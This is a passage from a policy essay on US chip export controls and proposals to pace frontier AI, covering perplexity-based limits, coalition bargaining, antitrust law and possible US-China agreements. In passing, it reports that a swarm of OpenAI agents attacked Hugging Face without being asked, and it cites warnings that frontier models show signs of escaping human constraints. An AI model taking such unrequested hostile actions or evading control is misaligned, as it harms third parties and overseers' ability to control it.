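Those who think the controls worked can point to China's shortage of computing power. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers prefer American chips for training when they are available, so they would probably buy them if they could. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029.

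On this view, the delay will also last. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, say export controls hold back Huawei's most important ways of catching up. Chinese factories cannot get the machines needed to print denser circuits, so Huawei has to compensate with larger packages and more chips.

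The opposing argument is that the controls gave Huawei customers it would never have won in an open market. Huawei's software used to be one of its worst weaknesses. Because DeepSeek was short of Nvidia chips, some of the best AI engineers in China worked on fixing that software, and they have now released the results for free. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, presents the release as a relief for domestic chipmakers, which had long had to adapt to software designed around Nvidia's chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 and perhaps by 2027. Government funding also grew, from about 139 billion yuan for China's first national chip fund in 2014 to 344 billion for its third in 2024.

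Still, the 2014 fund came eight years before the main controls, just as BeiDou came before the quarrel over Galileo. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even though Washington had approved its sale, which suggests that China wanted its own chips whether or not it could buy American ones. But the officials may have wanted this so strongly because the United States had already cut China off once. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell which is right from the growth in spending alone.

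Several observations would help to tell the two accounts apart:

- **Huawei's output in 2027.** With the foreign stockpile gone, production should stall if the controls are holding. If Huawei keeps growing on Chinese memory, self-sufficiency is closer than Epoch AI thinks.
- **What happens when American chips are on sale.** If legal sales cause orders for Huawei chips and investment in Chinese factories to fall, denial was driving a good part of both. If orders and investment don't change, China would probably have built the industry anyway.
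- **The trend before October 2022.** Chinese spending on chips was already rising. A comparison with other industries that Beijing wanted to build up, but that faced no foreign controls, would show how much of the later growth was unusual.
- **Training on Chinese chips.** A leading model trained from start to finish on Huawei hardware, and close to the American ones on private tests, would be the clearest sign that denial had stopped working.

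Both accounts could be right about different years. The controls may be depriving China of a great deal of computing power until 2030 and also ensuring that it has a stronger chip industry in 2035, when the United States would have nothing left to withhold. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems before 2030 should care mostly about the lost computing power, while someone who expects them later has more reason to worry about the stronger chip industry.

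For export controls to improve safety, American companies also have to use the time they gain for work such as testing. The controls don't require this, and the companies are racing one another as well as China. Parrack argues that the United States has a large enough advantage in computing power to slow down without losing its position, but takes seriously the objection that the controls might fail in the meantime.

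The third condition is also in some doubt. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad have made Chinese projects harder to measure, so American officials can't be sure how long their lead is. Beijing can also retaliate. *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, when China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents' summit in Shenzhen that month left the chip dispute unresolved. But denial has not ended all cooperation. In September the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for talking about AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and neither has so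 far closed it over the chip dispute.

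## Working through a current case: pacing frontier AI development

Since the summer of 2026, several leading AI companies have been discussing how to develop AI more slowly. They have not agreed on a rule, so nobody has formally refused one, but we can already see who might refuse. This section works through the six questions in order for a company and for China.

### The proposals

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. They wanted the option to slow down because competition discourages each company and country from doing so alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

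On 12 September Amodei went further and argued that companies must slow down now, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

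Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk replied "Dario is right" within about an hour and that Altman agreed soon afterwards. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the same day that the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of the replies Berkowitz quotes commits a company to a particular limit.

OpenAI offered more detail in November. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for a shared measure of progress and for limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman then proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only as safeguards improve.

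Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would require audits and embedded evaluators and would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally.

### What a limit would measure

Pachocki's measure, perplexity, describes how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If a model gives every word that actually comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm:

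log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th of *N* words. (Real models predict fragments of words.) Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the figures OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The figures describe one company's models, tested on that company's own code, but they support the claim that progress has sped up.

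Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to manipulate, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss, a measure equivalent to perplexity, but capability scores of 127 and 149.

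The size of this gap is partly known. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. A limit on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. We can only guess whether the leading companies' private models behave the same way, and those companies would have more reason to improve the later stages of training if the first stage were capped.

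Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a company could cheat. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite. More subtly, a company could train its model to avoid certain words that make up one in every thousand, giving each a probability of one in a billion. That would add about 0.02 to the model's log-perplexity, enough to hide almost a year of progress at the old rate or about seven weeks at the 2026 rate. Auditors would probably notice the missing letter, but they might struggle to decide whether an unusual training method was meant to cheat.

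### Which company could gain most by staying out

xAI and Meta already train advanced models, so a coalition can assume that both would continue without a deal. When a rival project is nearly certain, letting the company in is safer unless its terms would make the coalition more dangerous than an open race. What the coalition has to guess is how hard each company would push while the others held back.

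Suppose the coalition's members run at half speed and an outsider runs at full speed. An outsider that starts six months behind catches up after 12 months, while one that starts three years behind needs six years. The company with the most to gain from staying out is therefore a close follower with plenty of chips. The leader has less to gain, and may profit from a slowdown that preserves its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public.

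xAI fits the description of a follower with chips. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 that called for a pause in AI development, but he had not joined later industry-wide calls for a slowdown. His support for this one could reflect real concern, a trailing company's interest in slowing the leaders, or both. But SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic and Google for about $47 billion a year. Suppose racing while others slowed would raise xAI's chance of taking first place by 20 percentage points, and first place were worth $100 billion. Racing would then be worth $20 billion, and SpaceX would do better to sign if racing carried more than a 43% chance of losing a year's rent. The rent is known fairly well, but the value of first place is a guess. At $1 trillion, racing would be worth $200 billion, and the threat of losing a year's rent would not be enough.

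Meta's leaders did not endorse Amodei's plan that Saturday, although Meta later signed the White House accord. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so AI customers have less influence over it than over Anthropic or OpenAI. Its researchers may have more influence than those customers. Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement, as did its director of alignment. OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, but signing a request for government action is much weaker evidence that someone would quit than such a threat is.

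### What would bring the followers in

The form of the limit affects what each company would demand for joining. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on some test, xAI's score 94, and both gain a point a month. A common ceiling of 103 would stop the leader after three months and xAI after nine. If the ceiling lasted a year, the leader would lose nine months of progress and xAI three, and both would end the year at 103. If both had to run at half speed instead, the gap would stay at six points, and xAI would need 12 months instead of six to reach the leader's current score.

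A follower should therefore prefer a ceiling like the one OpenAI proposes, and a leader should prefer a speed limit. A ceiling might bring in xAI or Meta without any payment or special exemption. The drawback would come when the ceiling rose, because everyone would then start from the same level, and close races are sometimes the most dangerous kind in Stafford and colleagues' model. Raising the ceiling in small steps would reduce the reward for moving ahead first.

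The companies also have to decide who declares that a safety milestone has been met. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki names no adjudicator, and they want a reasonable third party in that role. A coalition could safely let a reluctant company help design the measurements, but giving it a veto over the adjudicator would be much riskier. No company has yet publicly demanded such a veto, so the coalition can still settle this point before anyone bargains over it.

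### If a company signs and races

A limit on models doesn't stop researchers from finding better ways to train them. A company could obey the limit for a year, save up its discoveries and then use them all at once. If Ivanov's estimate holds and research continues at its old speed, each month under a perplexity limit leaves about half a month of unused progress. After a year, a company could jump ahead by almost six months of progress, or three to eight months across Ivanov's range of uncertainty. A jump of that size is comparable to the leads companies now have over one another.

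Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm, because it would delay dangerous capabilities and the companies might lift it gradually. They would prefer to restrict the research too, but that would require more intrusive inspections. OpenAI and Anthropic have each revealed a little about their training by publishing their figures. xAI and Meta might refuse to publish theirs, and the coalition could learn something from the refusal.

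Evaluators also need to be backed by penalties. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The accord creates no penalties. Until a law does, a company that signs the accord and races anyway risks mainly its reputation, and a company that expects to take first place may accept that risk.

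### Competition law limits both answers

American companies that agree with each other to slow down could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Safety is a weak defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. There is some reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing for years to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled without admitting it.

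Excluding a competitor carries a similar risk. Anthropic could decide by itself to stop renting from SpaceX, if its contract allows. If Anthropic and Google agreed to stop renting until xAI signed, xAI could call the agreement a boycott. Courts treat boycotts most severely when the participants control something the excluded company needs to compete, such as chips.

| What companies might do | Likely legal risk in the United States |
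|---|---|
| Ask Congress together for a law that slows everyone | Low, because the law protects joint petitions to government |
| Adopt a limit alone, whatever others do | Low |
| Share safety research and testing methods | Usually low, but higher if they also share product plans |
| Agree not to train models beyond a limit | High |
| Agree not to supply a company that refuses to sign | High |

On 18 September, less than a week after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Similar statements don't prove an agreement, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to offer more than parallel behaviour. But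 in a 1939 case about cinema prices, it found that film distributors had conspired by knowingly going along with an invitation to act together, even though there was no direct proof that they had agreed among themselves. The subscribers would probably have to show that the companies acted on their statements and that customers got worse or more expensive products as a result.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both may be right, but about different activities. Companies can test models and share many research results under existing law, but a binding limit on training is much harder to defend. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Competition law would allow either company to slow down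 alone, but it would then lose ground to any company that didn't.

The main argument for an antitrust exemption is that companies found liable must pay three times the damage, so even a small chance of losing may deter useful talks. The main argument against it is that companies could use safety talks to divide markets or shut out newcomers. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with research and testing, but it would not stop private lawsuits, so it might not be enough for a joint limit on training.

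A law that imposed the limit would solve the problem more fully because it would bind xAI and Meta whether or not they agreed. Amodei wants Congress to pass such a law. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, but nobody yet knows whether it will pass. The companies have little reason to offer concessions to a holdout if passage looks likely, but otherwise they need terms that each would accept separately.

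### How long democracies can slow down alone

Even a law that bound every American company would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. If they slow by more, China will pull ahead, take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and perhaps gain the power to dominate democracies militarily.

If American and Chinese laboratories do research equally fast, a six-month lead gives American companies six months for safety work. They could use it by running at half speed for a year. Estimates of the lead range from about three to nine months, while Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. On this reasoning, the democracies cannot safely gain that much time by acting alone.

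Parrack disputes the premise that the lead is the right measure. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, it could run at 53% of full speed without losing ground. More generally, let *L* be the lead in months of Chinese progress, *u* the full speed of American research relative to Chinese research, and *v* the fraction of full speed at which American companies run. The extra time before China catches up is

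*L*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *uv*)

as long as *uv* is less than 1. The table shows the result when American companies run at half speed.

| Lead | Equal research speed | American research 1.5 times as fast | American research 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 90 months |

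The relative speed of research matters far more than the exact lead, and it is less certain. If American laboratories were almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown, yet it has stayed at a few months. One explanation is that Chinese developers copy much of what American laboratories discover. If so, Chinese developers would also have less to copy if American laboratories slowed down, and Amodei's claim would be too pessimistic. But Chinese developers could also close the gap suddenly by stealing a model, which is why Parrack wants American companies to spend some of the extra time on security.

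Parrack adds that going at full speed also has drawbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A steadier pace might avoid some of those delays.

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley replied to Amodei that any slowdown lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. This objection is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, if research speeds are equal, but weaker against a short one or an agreement that also binds China.

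*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) questions what a Chinese lead would mean. A country might have the best model but fewer factories, drones or engineers, and its lead might disappear with the next release. Bauschard also notes that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes that China's government would control it well enough to dominate others. Amodei mentions both dangers, but Bauschard is right that they call for different responses. If the main danger is an AI that nobody controls, staying ahead of China offers little protection.

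### Whether China would agree to slow down

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds the condition that each side must be confident enough that the other is also constrained.

Suppose two states each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that holds back while the other races gets 0. If racing alone is worth 2, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If racing alone is worth 4, it should race whatever the other does, and only a penalty can change that. Better inspections could therefore be enough in the first case but not in the second. Neither government has revealed which case it thinks it is in, and its view may depend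 on how likely it thinks the winner is to lose control of its AI.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. In these proposals, China asks for inclusion and access to technology but doesn't offer to slow its own AI development.

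More recent statements show greater concern about the technology itself. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. These statements suggest high-level concern, but an essay in a party journal falls well short of an offer to the United States.

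The terms would also have to give China a reason to join. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. A speed limit would preserve the American lead, so by Salib's argument China would reject it. A common ceiling would let China catch up to the same level and then stop. That might satisfy China, but it would require the United States to give up the lead that Anthropic and many American officials say democracies must keep.

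Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. The two policies can support each other if China believes the controls will ease once it accepts limits and submits to checks. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, they give it no reason to sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three bills on chips. Congress could write conditions for easing the controls into such bills, though this would trade away part of the American lead in computing power.

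The language of the debate may make a deal harder. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), objects to Amodei's description of a Chinese lead as a "grave danger" and cites a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public less willing to cooperate with them. The study did not cover political leaders. Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, raises the more serious concern that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or sabotage American projects if they thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage.

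### What the two governments could agree first

The two governments could start with promises that require them to reveal little, then add others as they get better at checking compliance. The United States therefore doesn't have to choose immediately between a full treaty and no agreement.

| Possible agreement | What each side would have to reveal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report dangerous incidents through a hotline | Only the incidents it chooses to report | The White House has taken steps to set one up |
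| Write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify limits | Some of its testing and monitoring methods | IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue for this |
| Agree on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown | How its most advanced models perform | Wagman proposes this, with enforceable brakes |
| Limit automated AI research | What its largest data centres are running | The methods of verification are not ready |

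The United States gives up little by taking the first two steps, whatever China intends. The fourth could be disastrous if China cheated and the United States did not notice. The third carries a risk between these, because a state could hide its best model and submit a weaker one for testing. Preparing verification now is therefore useful even to someone who doubts that China will ever agree to a limit.

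Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this gradual approach is too slow. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

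Much of their disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. If one extra year is enough, the United States might manage alone using its lead in computing power, and could refuse a Chinese demand for large concessions. If the work takes ten years, almost no plausible lead is long enough, and much larger concessions would be justified to secure China's participation.
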